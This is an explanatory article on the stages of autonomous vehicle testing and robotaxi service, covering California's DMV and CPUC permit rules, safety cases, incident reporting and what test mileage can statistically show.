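# Driverless testing with no one aboard and rides with paying passengers in autonomous vehicles

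## Who is in the car, who can intervene and who pays

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving within stated limits. Companies run such cars on public roads in the United States, China and Britain, most visibly as robotaxis, which people hail with a phone app. In a new city, a company usually starts with a trained employee behind the wheel, later sends the car out with no one aboard, then carries employees or guests who ride free, and finally sells rides to the public. Reporters and companies tend to call every stage after the employee leaves the driver's seat "driverless".

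Two reports on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used "driverless" for different stages of service. At the start of September 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) used it for rides that Waymo was gradually opening to users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Five weeks later, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) used it for the start of a test phase, when people in Detroit could see the cars but not book them. Readers could not tell from the word whether those cars were empty or had Waymo's own staff inside.

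"Fully autonomous" and "launch" are just as ambiguous. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) used the first term to mean that Waymo would take the human supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego* (Aere, 2026) covered the same step, but its headline could easily be read as announcing the opening of a taxi service. San Diegans could first hail a car on 1 September, nearly eight weeks later, according to *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (KGTV, 2026). *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that fully autonomous rides in Denver were still weeks away ten months after Waymo had "launched" there.

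SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the closest thing to a shared set of definitions. It is a standard from an engineers' association, and both Waymo and California's regulators borrow its terms. It defines "driverless operation" to include both cars with no one aboard and cars whose occupants neither take part in the driving nor have a duty to take over. By that definition, Compton's headline was correct, and so was Kast and Grainer's if no one in the Detroit cars was responsible for taking over.

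SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, the top three of which involve an automated driving system. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, and must stop the car by itself if something fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain. This domain is the set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the system is supposed to work. A Level 5 system can drive without such a person on any road that a competent human could manage. Webb, Smith and colleagues explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that Waymo's Level 4 system would not accept a trip that started, ended or passed outside its permitted area. SAE International objects to calling a system with such limits "fully automated".

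The levels do not identify the stage either. A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm that level. A Level 4 system is still Level 4 when a test driver sits with hands near the wheel, ready to correct it. A press release that mentions Level 4 could therefore refer to any row of the table below.

### The three questions

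"Driverless" runs together three things that a reader would want to know separately: who can intervene, who is riding, and whether anyone pays.

A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over at once. This arrangement gives staff the most control. A safety monitor is an employee elsewhere in the car who can stop it or call for help but cannot drive it normally. Staff may also follow the car in another vehicle. Tesla has used both safety monitors and following vehicles in Austin. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from another location. A remote assistant only advises or instructs the automated driving system, for example by drawing a path around an obstacle, while the system keeps driving.

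The difference between the two remote jobs matters because a car with a remote driver still has a human driver. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. However, its definition of driverless operation concerns only the people on board, so a car can qualify while someone in an office stands ready to take the controls. Webb, Smith and colleagues used a narrower definition, which excluded cars if the company expected a human driver, in the car or elsewhere, to take over. Waymo's later term "rider-only" also means that no human driver or employee is at the controls, whether or not a passenger is aboard.

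Safety monitors, employees who watch the road with a finger near a stop button, fit SAE International's definitions badly because they resemble both passengers and remote drivers. A passenger who pulls an emergency stop lever is still a passenger under those definitions. But a person in the back seat who watches for obstacles while the car parks itself, and stops it by letting go of a button, is a remote driver.

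An autonomous vehicle may carry no one, employees, invited guests or the general public. Journalists often ride as guests. *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026) describes a preview about two weeks before Waymo began opening rides in Denver to the public. Who pays is the easiest of the three questions to check, and it matters legally. In California, "driverless testing" covers empty cars and cars with unpaying passengers, while rides for a fee count as "deployment", which is outside the testing programme. The draft rules in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* let members of the public ride in a test car only if no money changes hands.

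The usual path looks like this.

| Stage | Who can intervene | Who is riding | Does anyone pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Safety driver, at once | Company staff | No |
| Empty-vehicle testing | Remote assistant; at some companies a remote driver or staff in a following car | No one | No |
| Employee rides | Remote staff; sometimes a safety monitor in the car | Employees | No |
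| Guest rides | Remote staff; sometimes a safety monitor | Invited guests, or members of the public | No |
| Paid service | Remote staff | The public | Yes |

Companies do not always follow this order. Waymo charged fares in Phoenix before it removed the driver, and Tesla carried paying passengers in Austin before it ran empty cars. Who is in the car, who can intervene and who pays can change independently, which is the main reason to ask about each separately.

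### What each stage can show

Suppose an automated car stops in a live lane because it cannot find a path its rules allow. A burst water main has closed the junction, cones cover two lanes, the signals still show green, and a police officer is waving traffic through a filling station.

If a car with a safety driver fails to follow a police officer's wave, the driver takes the wheel, follows the signal and is gone in ten seconds. Motorists behind see only a slight hesitation. Because the driver stepped in, the system's fault barely affects traffic and is recorded only in a log.

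Engineers use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In the method that Webb, Smith and colleagues set out, the software drives on public roads with an operator aboard. For each moment at which the operator took over, analysts simulate what the software would have done next and how other road users, such as a cyclist or a following driver, would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate its severity. They then compare the predicted collision rates with a benchmark for human drivers in similar conditions.

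This method has an advantage over pure simulation because the software controlled an actual car for nearly all of the distance. But the modelled part covers exactly the seconds when the operator thought something was wrong, and Waymo's staff admitted a fair degree of uncertainty about both the reactions of other people and the human benchmark. The method mattered a lot to Waymo because so few of its miles were driverless. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported over 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with an operator in the driver's seat. Only 74,000 were driverless, fewer than one mile in 270.

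At the closed junction, the simulated result might look quite good, because a stationary car doesn't run into anything. Waymo also tracked trips that the system would have failed to finish, and that measure would record the stop. It is harder to simulate how long the car would have blocked the lane, because that depends on remote staff who never had to deal with it.

**With the car empty**, the system must first reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue its trip. SAE International allows for a stop on the shoulder, a return to the depot or a halt in the current path of travel, depending on what has failed and where. A car stopped in a live lane can therefore meet the definition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the condition is only the least risky state available at the time and need not be safe.

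Next the car sends a request for help. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, which is close to this case, a car meets unannounced roadworks, a person elsewhere supplies a new path, and the car follows it and completes the trip. Kröger and Brettin are less optimistic about how this works in practice, because the person may be looking after several cars, with incomplete data from each, and may have to go from near-idleness to a demanding problem within seconds. They think errors are likely, though fewer as staff gain experience. They were writing about privately owned cars. A robotaxi company should have an easier time because it has its own trained staff and a limited area to learn, but it faces the same workload problem.

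The paper also identifies a gap in the rules. European Union law lets a stopped car resume driving only after the system or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Beyond that, EU, German, Swiss and US rules give no detailed procedure for getting the car moving again or taking it away. The EU test is awkward to apply to the burst main, because the junction is still closed even after somebody has found a way round it. If the assistant cannot find a way round and the company does not use remote driving (Waymo did not in 2020), an employee has to travel to the car and move it, and a bus or a fire engine may be stuck behind it until then.

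Empty-vehicle testing is the earliest stage that can test the car together with the control room and the recovery crew. Waymo reviewed the removal of the operator in more detail than any other step. The document that supports such a step is generally called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its intended use. Waymo also started each driverless operation with few cars in a limited area. That is prudent, but it means that early success is little evidence of how a large fleet would perform in difficult conditions.

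**With a passenger aboard**, the car has to find places where someone can get in and out, which may be harder than driving the miles in between. Passengers leave doors open and belts unfastened, lean across to the steering wheel, fall ill, fall asleep or become frightened. Kröger and Brettin include negligent behaviour and violent interventions by occupants among their nearly 30 causes of an emergency stop. None of these problems with passengers can arise in an empty car, and testing one cannot show whether a person will get out safely if the cabin fills with smoke.

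At the junction, the control room now has to deal with a passenger as well as the cones. An employee probably knows to stay belted, press the support button and wait, but a guest on a first ride may get out after three minutes and walk into moving traffic. Waymo's passengers in 2020 could speak to a support team immediately, which helps if they think to do it and the person who answers can see what is happening outside the car. Employee rides are a fairly weak test of how passengers will behave, because employees have had instructions and have reasons to follow the rules. Guest rides are better evidence, although the company still chooses the guests and often the time of the ride.

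**With paying customers**, the company gives up much of its choice over where and when the cars drive. Charging fares tends to coincide with open access, longer hours and more cars, and customers ask for stops such as a stadium exit or a hospital entrance in the rain. The fare itself doesn't test the driving, since a free service open to everyone at all hours would bring the same streets and the same drunk passengers at two in the morning. The operational design domain still limits where and in what conditions the cars can drive, so even a busy paid service is evidence only about the area and conditions it covers.

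Charging fares directly raises the cost of stopping. When a company keeps its cars in the garage during a storm, it loses a day of data if it is only testing, but revenue and perhaps customers if it carries paying passengers. Suppose the main bursts at half past five on a Friday. Ten cars might reach the junction within a few minutes and all request help from the same few assistants, a load that a three-car test would never have created. Someone then has to order the fleet to avoid the area, which strands people who have already booked. In 2020, Waymo had engineers on call around the clock who could restrict all or part of the fleet. Only the paid stage can show how readily staff use that power when it means losing fares.

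### Who bears the risk

Passengers join this sequence late and by choice, but people outside the car are part of it from the first day. *Mutual Benefit (2024)*, a paper on sharing autonomous vehicle data, argues that companies testing on public roads are in effect experimenting on everyone their cars encounter. Such testing matches the definition of research in the Common Rule, the main US regulation on human subjects in federally funded studies. Companies can get informed consent from riders before they get in, but not from every pedestrian.

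The standard example is the Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car with a safety driver in the seat killed a woman who was crossing the road. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* recounts that the system had detected her six seconds earlier but classed her as an unknown object. Most people would guess that testing with a safety driver is the safest stage, but it still depended on that person staying alert, and the woman who died had not agreed to take part.

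With the safety driver removed and no one aboard, the car can still harm people outside it. At the closed junction, they include the motorcyclist who comes up too fast behind the stopped car and the patient waiting for the ambulance. Employee rides put staff at risk again, and their consent is limited because declining a ride may be awkward at work. Guests and customers can refuse more freely. The later stages expose the motorcyclist to more of these cars without offering any new choice.

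All traffic imposes risk on strangers, and nobody asks pedestrians for permission before a seventeen-year-old drives alone for the first time. The case for treating automated cars differently is that a company is running a trial to find out how a new system performs, and will keep most of what it learns. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management (2020)* suggests weighing a road user's exposure to risk by vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Pedestrians are highly vulnerable, and they have neither chosen the risk nor consented to it.

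The proposed remedies differ in ambition. *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Hepner, 2023) calls for more robust informed consent, which would alert people who do not realise they are part of an experiment. Markings on the car or announcements in the neighbourhood could probably provide that notice, but people who read it would still have to cross the street, so they could not easily refuse to take part. *Mutual Benefit* draws on emergency medicine, where US rules allow research on patients who cannot consent if the researchers first consult the community. Approval by public authorities could largely fill the same role in road testing, and companies might owe the public some of their data in return. How well approval fills that role depends on what the authority examines before it lets a company move from one stage to the next.

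## California's vehicle permits: safety driver, driverless testing, deployment

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a company may move from one stage to the next. It issues a drivered testing permit for cars with a safety driver, a driverless testing permit for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and a deployment permit for cars in commercial service or in private hands. The current rules date from 28 April 2026, when the DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace the rules that first let companies test on the state's roads with the driver's seat empty. The California DMV (2018) gave its reasons for those earlier rules in February 2018.

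The new rules also allow trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The California Public Utilities Commission still regulates robotaxi companies separately, and its requirements have not changed, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Articles about the draft regulations are an unreliable guide to the law because the California DMV revised the text twice. It published the first version in April 2025, then received 80 written comments and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco before making the revisions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists many provisions that the DMV dropped or rewrote, including one of the programme's best-known reports.

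### Where testing ends

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as the operation of a car by the company's employees, contractors or other people it has authorised, to assess, demonstrate or validate what the automated driving system can do. A passenger is an occupant with no role in operating the car while the system is engaged. Passengers may summon the car and enter a destination, but they do not switch the system on, monitor the car or drive it. The final text keeps the draft's provision allowing members of the public to ride in a test car if they pay nothing and the company receives no compensation.

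The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment broadly, to include operation by members of the public, sale, lease, carrying people or goods for a fee, and any other commercial offer outside a testing programme.

A company that receives compensation for a ride or delivery needs a deployment permit, whether or not anyone is aboard. An empty car that delivers groceries for a fee is in deployment, for example. A car that carries passengers free of charge can be a test car, but not if someone else pays the company for the rides, as a shopping centre might do for its customers. The testing rules set no limit on the number of unpaid passengers, so as far as the DMV is concerned, a company could in principle open a free service to a whole city on a driverless testing permit.

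A deployment permit, California's most advanced, can also cover privately owned cars that still need a driver. A company must have one to sell the public a Level 3 car, which requires a person ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz received a deployment permit for a Level 3 system in 2023.

In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for an earlier set of rules, the DMV said a ban on compensation fitted the purpose of testing because it was regulating tests of the vehicles, not tests of particular uses for them. But charging a fare doesn't change how a car drives. The ban probably does more to slow growth, since a company that can't charge has to pay for every test ride itself.

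California's definitions do not clearly cover a safety monitor who sits in the front passenger seat. Someone who monitors the car does not count as a passenger, and a test driver must be in the driver's seat. A company that moves its employee from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat therefore needs a driverless testing permit, even though a trained person is still in the car. On a literal reading, the monitor might be a remote driver, because California defines that role as someone outside the driver's seat who performs part of the driving, including braking, and does not say that the person must be outside the car.

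### What each permit requires

A company can get a permit to test with a safety driver without any experience on public roads. It must first have tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain as closely as practicable, and reasonably concluded that they are safe to test on public roads. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in judgments for death, injury or property damage, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. The amount is the same for the driverless testing permit and does not rise with the number of cars.

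Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point in that time and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies them. Their training must include practice at recovering from dangerous situations, and the instruction must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system. These conditions are sensible because safety at this stage depends on one person's attention, as the Tempe crash showed. But a clean driving record is weak evidence that someone can stay attentive for a whole shift while watching a system that mostly drives well.

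Before testing without a driver, a company must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver aboard, throughout its intended operational design domain. The automated driving system must be Level 4 or 5, and the company must keep its drivered permit for as long as it holds the driverless one. To deploy without a driver, the company then needs another 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit, for a total of 100,000. Level 3 cars have no driverless testing stage and move to deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

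| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless deployment | To change an approved operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 50,000 more on the driverless permit | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles (top speed 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 more | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 more | 250,000 |

Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles in other states if conditions are comparable and they supply the data California would have required. Carmakers get no such allowance, so Waymo's long record in Phoenix does not count towards the threshold.

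The last column applies when a company wants new areas, new road types, different hours, a different vehicle model or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For changes to driverless testing, the company must drive the 25,000 miles with a test driver, so a company already running empty cars in one place has to use test drivers again to prepare for the next. For changes to a deployment permit, miles driven under either testing permit count.

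Fleet size is missing from that list. A company can go from ten driverless test cars to 1,000 by filing an update and paying small fees, without driving any new test miles. This seems like a real gap, since a large fleet can overload the control room in ways a small one cannot. The DMV can later order a company to cut its fleet, but it would usually do so after something had gone wrong.

California requires **remote support** for cars with no one in the driver's seat. The company must continuously monitor each car and its communication link over a network with a backup, and explain what the car does if the link fails. Cars designed to carry passengers must allow two-way communication with those passengers. The company must also explain what its staff will do when a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and send photographs of the equipment they use, including joysticks and keyboards.

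The DMV sets stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers need an individual permit and a driving record about as clean as a test driver's. Remote assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. The draft would have required permits for assistants too, but the DMV accepted the industry's argument that assistants only give guidance while the car drives itself, and that permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. The rules do not limit how many cars one assistant may oversee. A company only has to describe how it calculates the number of staff it needs, so companies largely decide for themselves how to handle the workload problem that Kröger and Brettin raised.

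Since 1 July 2026, companies with light driverless vehicles have had to certify that police and firefighters can reach a remote worker who understands the car's situation within 30 seconds, both by telephone and through a voice device at the car. That worker must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as directed or let an official move it. If officials send an electronic message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. At the burst water main, this could stop the eleventh car from arriving if someone at the scene sends the message.

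Each company must also publish a first responder interaction plan. The plan covers how to approach the car, tell whether it is still driving itself, cut the electrical power, find out whether anyone is inside and get them out, including where to cut the bodywork. Companies must review the plan every year and train local crews. They must also tell local authorities the roads, dates and hours of driverless testing and the number of cars, but they do not need their consent.

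Most of these duties carry over to deployment. The company must show financial cover beyond what it holds for testing, and the DMV waits 30 days after a public notice before it approves a car that needs no driver. A testing permit lasts two years, while a deployment permit remains in effect until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

### The safety case

Every applicant must describe its safety case, even for testing with a safety driver. The California DMV lists 14 elements that the description should cover. Ten apply to every permit: the intended use, the system's design, its integration into the vehicle, testing and validation, interactions between people and the system, safety management, fleet maintenance, incident response, what happens after a crash, and cybersecurity. The other four apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

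| Element required only for driverless testing and deployment | What the description covers |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work |
| Remote operations | What triggers a request for help, response times, what the remote worker sees, average and maximum delays on the link, and training |
| First responder interactions | How the car and the company deal with police, fire and medical crews |
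| Misuse | Guidance for passengers, and how the system responds when someone misuses the car |

Remote operations, emergency crews and misuse make sense on the list, because a safety driver would deal with all of them in person. The operational design domain is a more surprising item, because the 50,000 miles with a test driver have to cover that same domain. Perhaps the DMV expects companies to still be working out the domain's limits at that stage. A company that sells Level 3 cars can leave out elements that don't fit if it gives a reason.

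The DMV receives a description of the argument and the evidence, not the evidence itself. In the draft, it had asked for a completed safety case that complied with relevant standards. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that no single overarching standard exists and that the full evidence could be long and highly technical. Companies must instead name the standards and methods they applied and explain how their evidence supports the conclusion. The DMV may bring in outside experts.

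San Francisco's transport planners had wanted a much tougher process. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), they doubted that the DMV had the money and expertise to review documents that often run to hundreds of pages, and suggested that the companies pay for independent reviewers. They also asked for a numerical definition of "unreasonable risk", perhaps by comparison with a sober, attentive human driver in the same conditions. The final rules use the phrase throughout but don't define it numerically.

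The draft rules required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority thought that the DMV should decide what was material, and that companies should resubmit the whole document at least once a year so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. Companies complained that "material" was unclear, and the DMV deleted the requirement. The DMV now receives a safety case only when a company applies for a permit, renews one or changes its operation, or when the DMV requests one. Deployment permits never need renewal, so a company that stays within its approved limits could run for years on software very different from what it first described without submitting a new safety case, unless the DMV requests one.

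### What companies report at each stage

The main measure that companies report to the DMV depends on whether a safety driver is in the car. If there is one, the company reports each system failure that the driver had to handle. Otherwise, it reports each vehicle immobilization, in which the car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue. An immobilization ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away, either at the scene or remotely.

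| | Testing with a test driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | System failures the driver handled | Immobilizations | Immobilizations |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No regular report |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Crash reports follow the federal deadlines instead of the monthly or quarterly schedule. A hard-braking report is due when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second. Testing companies must also report what object the car's system identified as the reason for braking, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". That answer would help find cars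 that brake for objects that aren't there, which can cause a crash behind them. Unfortunately, the regular reports stop at deployment, when the cars drive most.

The older rules required companies to report every disengagement, meaning each time a test car left autonomous mode, and journalists used to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and, in its view, gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry was united against expanding them. Its objection was fair, because a company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would look worse than one that told them to wait, and miles on an empty suburban road counted as much as miles downtown.

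SFCTA still wanted disengagement rates, including during deployment. The new rules certainly lose some information. For example, a test driver at a closed junction might take the wheel because the car cannot interpret a police officer's hand signal. The old rules counted this as a disengagement, but the new ones count it only if it followed a system failure, which the California DMV defines as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. A car that works as designed may not have malfunctioned, even if it cannot interpret the signal. However, the definition includes cases where performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the reporting form lists construction and the actions of other road users among the possible causes. Companies could honestly disagree about the case, which would make their totals hard to compare.

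One clause requires companies to report a failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. Waymo's simulated replays of takeovers may still help its engineers, but the company can't leave out a failure because a replay was reassuring.

Immobilization reports should be more informative. They give the time and place, how many minutes the car stood still before someone drove it, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks. Companies must also say whether several of their cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other.

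The definition may exclude some long stops. If a remote assistant draws a path around the cones after 20 minutes and the car drives off by itself, the stop does not seem to count, even if it held up buses, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. The form makes this less clear by listing a remote assistant's command among the ways to clear the lane. Read strictly, the measure counts only stops that remote assistance could not resolve, so a company can lower its total by improving either its software or its remote assistants. The total is therefore reasonable for judging a service but a poor measure of the software alone.

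### What 50,000 miles can show

The mileage thresholds are the only numerical test of experience in the permit process. What would a company have proved if it met one without a crash?

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the rate per mile. Setting that chance at 5% gives *rn* ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three": after *n* miles without a crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound is one crash per 16,700 miles. Most American motorists drive about that far in a year or so, and very few crash that often.

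Suppose human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles. This figure is an illustration, since the real one depends heavily on the roads and on what counts as a crash. The table shows how often systems of different quality would drive the DMV's threshold distance, or the one million miles that SFCTA proposed as a bare minimum, without a crash.

| True crash rate | Expected crashes in 50,000 miles | Chance of none | Expected crashes in 1 million miles | Chance of none |
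|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 0.1 | 90% | 2 | 14% |
| Twice as high | 0.2 | 82% | 4 | 2% |
| Ten times as high | 1 | 37% | 20 | About 2 in a billion |

A system that crashes ten times as often as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A human-level system is only about two and a half times as likely to do so, so a clean record over that distance is only weak evidence that a system is as safe as a human driver. A million miles would almost certainly expose the more dangerous system, but might not expose one that crashes twice as often as human drivers. That system would have about a 24% chance of two crashes or fewer, and a human-level system would average two over the same distance.

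The first 50,000 miles are weak evidence of what the system would do alone, because a test driver is aboard to prevent crashes. The software also changes along the way, so a version that no longer exists may have driven the early miles. Above all, the rule does not require a crash-free record. A company whose cars had crashed five times could still apply, and the DMV would have to decide whether the crashes amounted to an unreasonable risk.

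San Francisco's planners also compared the mileage requirement with traffic on the Bay Bridge, which covers more than 50,000 miles in a single three-hour morning peak. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. A company could therefore go from its first miles with a safety driver to eligibility for driverless deployment in under two months, leaving aside time for paperwork. The planners added that a company could name all of California as its domain and qualify by driving the length of the state and back 30 times. The rules do not say how the miles must be spread over streets, hours or weather, though the DMV could object that such a trip does not cover the domain "throughout".

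Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so it takes many more miles to show that a fleet's death rate is low. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure, which also follows from the rule of three, is 5,500 times the DMV's threshold. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. No regulator could sensibly demand this before the first driverless trip, because the cars must drive to collect the miles.

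The DMV has defended its mileage thresholds mainly against people who wanted them lowered. One member of the public asked for lower requirements for companies with proven safety records. The DMV replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had based the figures on experience in California and industry data, to ensure enough evidence before driverless operation or deployment. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, argued that mileage is not a reliable sign of safety and that the DMV should rely on the safety case instead. The DMV agreed that the safety case was critical but kept the mileage requirements to make sure truck companies had enough experience in conditions like those they would face.

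Aurora and San Francisco thus agreed that the mileage proved little but drew opposite conclusions. The DMV's position is easier to defend if the mileage is an entry condition that a company must meet before it can advance on the strength of its safety case. Driving 50,000 miles provides far too little evidence about serious crashes, but much better evidence about common problems. If a driverless car gets stuck once in 1,000 miles, the threshold yields about 50 immobilizations, enough to put the true rate between roughly one in 760 and one in 1,350 miles. Engineers, and regulators who read the reports, could learn a lot from those incidents. But the rules set no maximum rate of immobilizations, so even a well-measured bad result does not automatically bar a company from the next permit.

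Another approach is to create rare dangers deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan proposed a two-part assessment that does this. A "driver licensing test" checks whether the car reacts competently to other road users in set situations. A "driving intelligence test" then places it in realistic simulated traffic with a higher share of dangerous encounters, and uses the results to estimate how often it would crash in ordinary driving. When they tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, it passed six of the 14 situations in the licensing test.

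A few hours of testing in simulation or on a track can include more difficult encounters than months of ordinary driving, and an outside body can give every company the same test. But the estimated crash rate depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and companies could tune their software to a known set of situations. The DMV would also learn little from a track test about the control room or the recovery crew. Such tests seem most useful as an addition to the road miles, particularly before the safety driver is removed. The DMV has shown little interest in them. When members of the public asked for a "strike system" after close calls or crashes, it rejected both that idea and DMV-run tests before a permit, because it saw both as part of an enforcement model built around human drivers. It preferred to rely on the safety case and the reports.

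### Who holds the permits

The number of companies falls sharply at each step. In 2025, about 30 companies could test in California with a safety driver, and about half a dozen could test without one. Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo had deployment permits, but only Waymo was using its permit to run a large robotaxi service. Mercedes-Benz's permit was for its Level 3 system, which requires the owner to be in the driver's seat, and Nuro's dated from its years as a delivery company.

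Test mileage is a poor measure of which companies drive the most, because it excludes miles driven under a deployment permit. In the 12 months to November 2023, companies reported about nine million test miles, roughly a third of them with nobody in the driver's seat. A company's reported mileage could fall when it moved from testing to paid service, even if its cars were driving more. SFCTA called this a major gap, because crashes become frequent enough to measure only after deployment, and a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. The final rules close the gap by requiring deployment permit holders to file quarterly reports of the miles each car drives in autonomous mode, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect.

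## California's passenger permits: free rides and paid rides

A company with a DMV driverless testing permit may carry passengers for free, but it cannot offer those rides to the public until it also has a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC regulates private companies that carry passengers, and it classifies robotaxi companies, like limousine firms, as charter-party carriers. State law defines such a carrier as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle on a public highway for compensation, but the CPUC requires a permit for free rides too.

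The ordinary rules for these carriers mostly concern running a transport business. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) explains that carriers must hold insurance, maintain their vehicles, train their drivers and test them for drugs and alcohol. The Commission can fine carriers, bring charges, or disconnect the telephones of a firm that operates without a permit.

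The DMV decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and the CPUC does not repeat that assessment. The CPUC requires a matching DMV permit for each permit it issues, and if the DMV suspends its permit, the matching CPUC permit is suspended automatically. A CPUC permit therefore shows that the company has met separate requirements about passengers, but it is no extra evidence that the car drives well.

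### The four programmes

The CPUC has four passenger programmes. Rides are free in the two pilot programmes and paid in the two deployment programmes, and each type has a "drivered" version, with a safety driver, and a "driverless" version, without one. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists the DMV permit that each programme requires.

| Programme | Driver's seat | Fares | Can strangers share a ride? | DMV permit required |
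|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Safety driver | No | The 2018 ban names only driverless rides | Drivered testing |
| Driverless pilot | Empty | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | Empty | Yes | Yes, if the company's safety plan covers it | Deployment |

A company can charge for rides with a safety driver before it can charge for rides without one. The CPUC (2022) gave Waymo and Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, permission to charge for rides with a safety driver on the same day. Each company only had to hold a DMV deployment permit and ask the CPUC to convert a drivered pilot permit in good standing. Driverless deployment takes longer because the public can protest the application and the commissioners vote on it.

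| Permit | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | February 2020 | July 2019 |
| Driverless pilot | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| Drivered deployment | February 2022 | February 2022 |
| Driverless deployment | June 2022, widened in August 2023 | August 2023 |

CalChamber's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021) reported that Cruise was the first company in the driverless pilot. Cruise could therefore carry the public free in cars without a driver before it could charge for any rides. Waymo got its permits in a different order. Between November 2022 and August 2023, it could charge passengers in San Francisco if an employee sat at the wheel, but had to carry them free if the driver's seat was empty. A free Waymo ride in that period could therefore be better evidence than a paid one of what the car could do without a driver.

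According to Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*, Cruise's permit allowed it to sell rides with a safety driver aboard only on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. Waymo could sell them at any hour and at up to 65 mph, in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties.

### What the Commission thought a fare would change

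The Commission created the two pilots in May 2018 and banned fares in both. It wanted the public to see the rides as different from ordinary transport, so that passengers would be more attentive and give useful feedback. The DMV also banned compensation, but for a different reason.

The 2018 decision also required a car to spend at least 30 days in permitted operation before joining a pilot, although an April draft by the CPUC (2018) had listed 90 days for driverless service. Driverless cars had to keep passengers in contact with a remote operator. They could not serve airports or carry strangers together, and the Commission also barred unaccompanied children.

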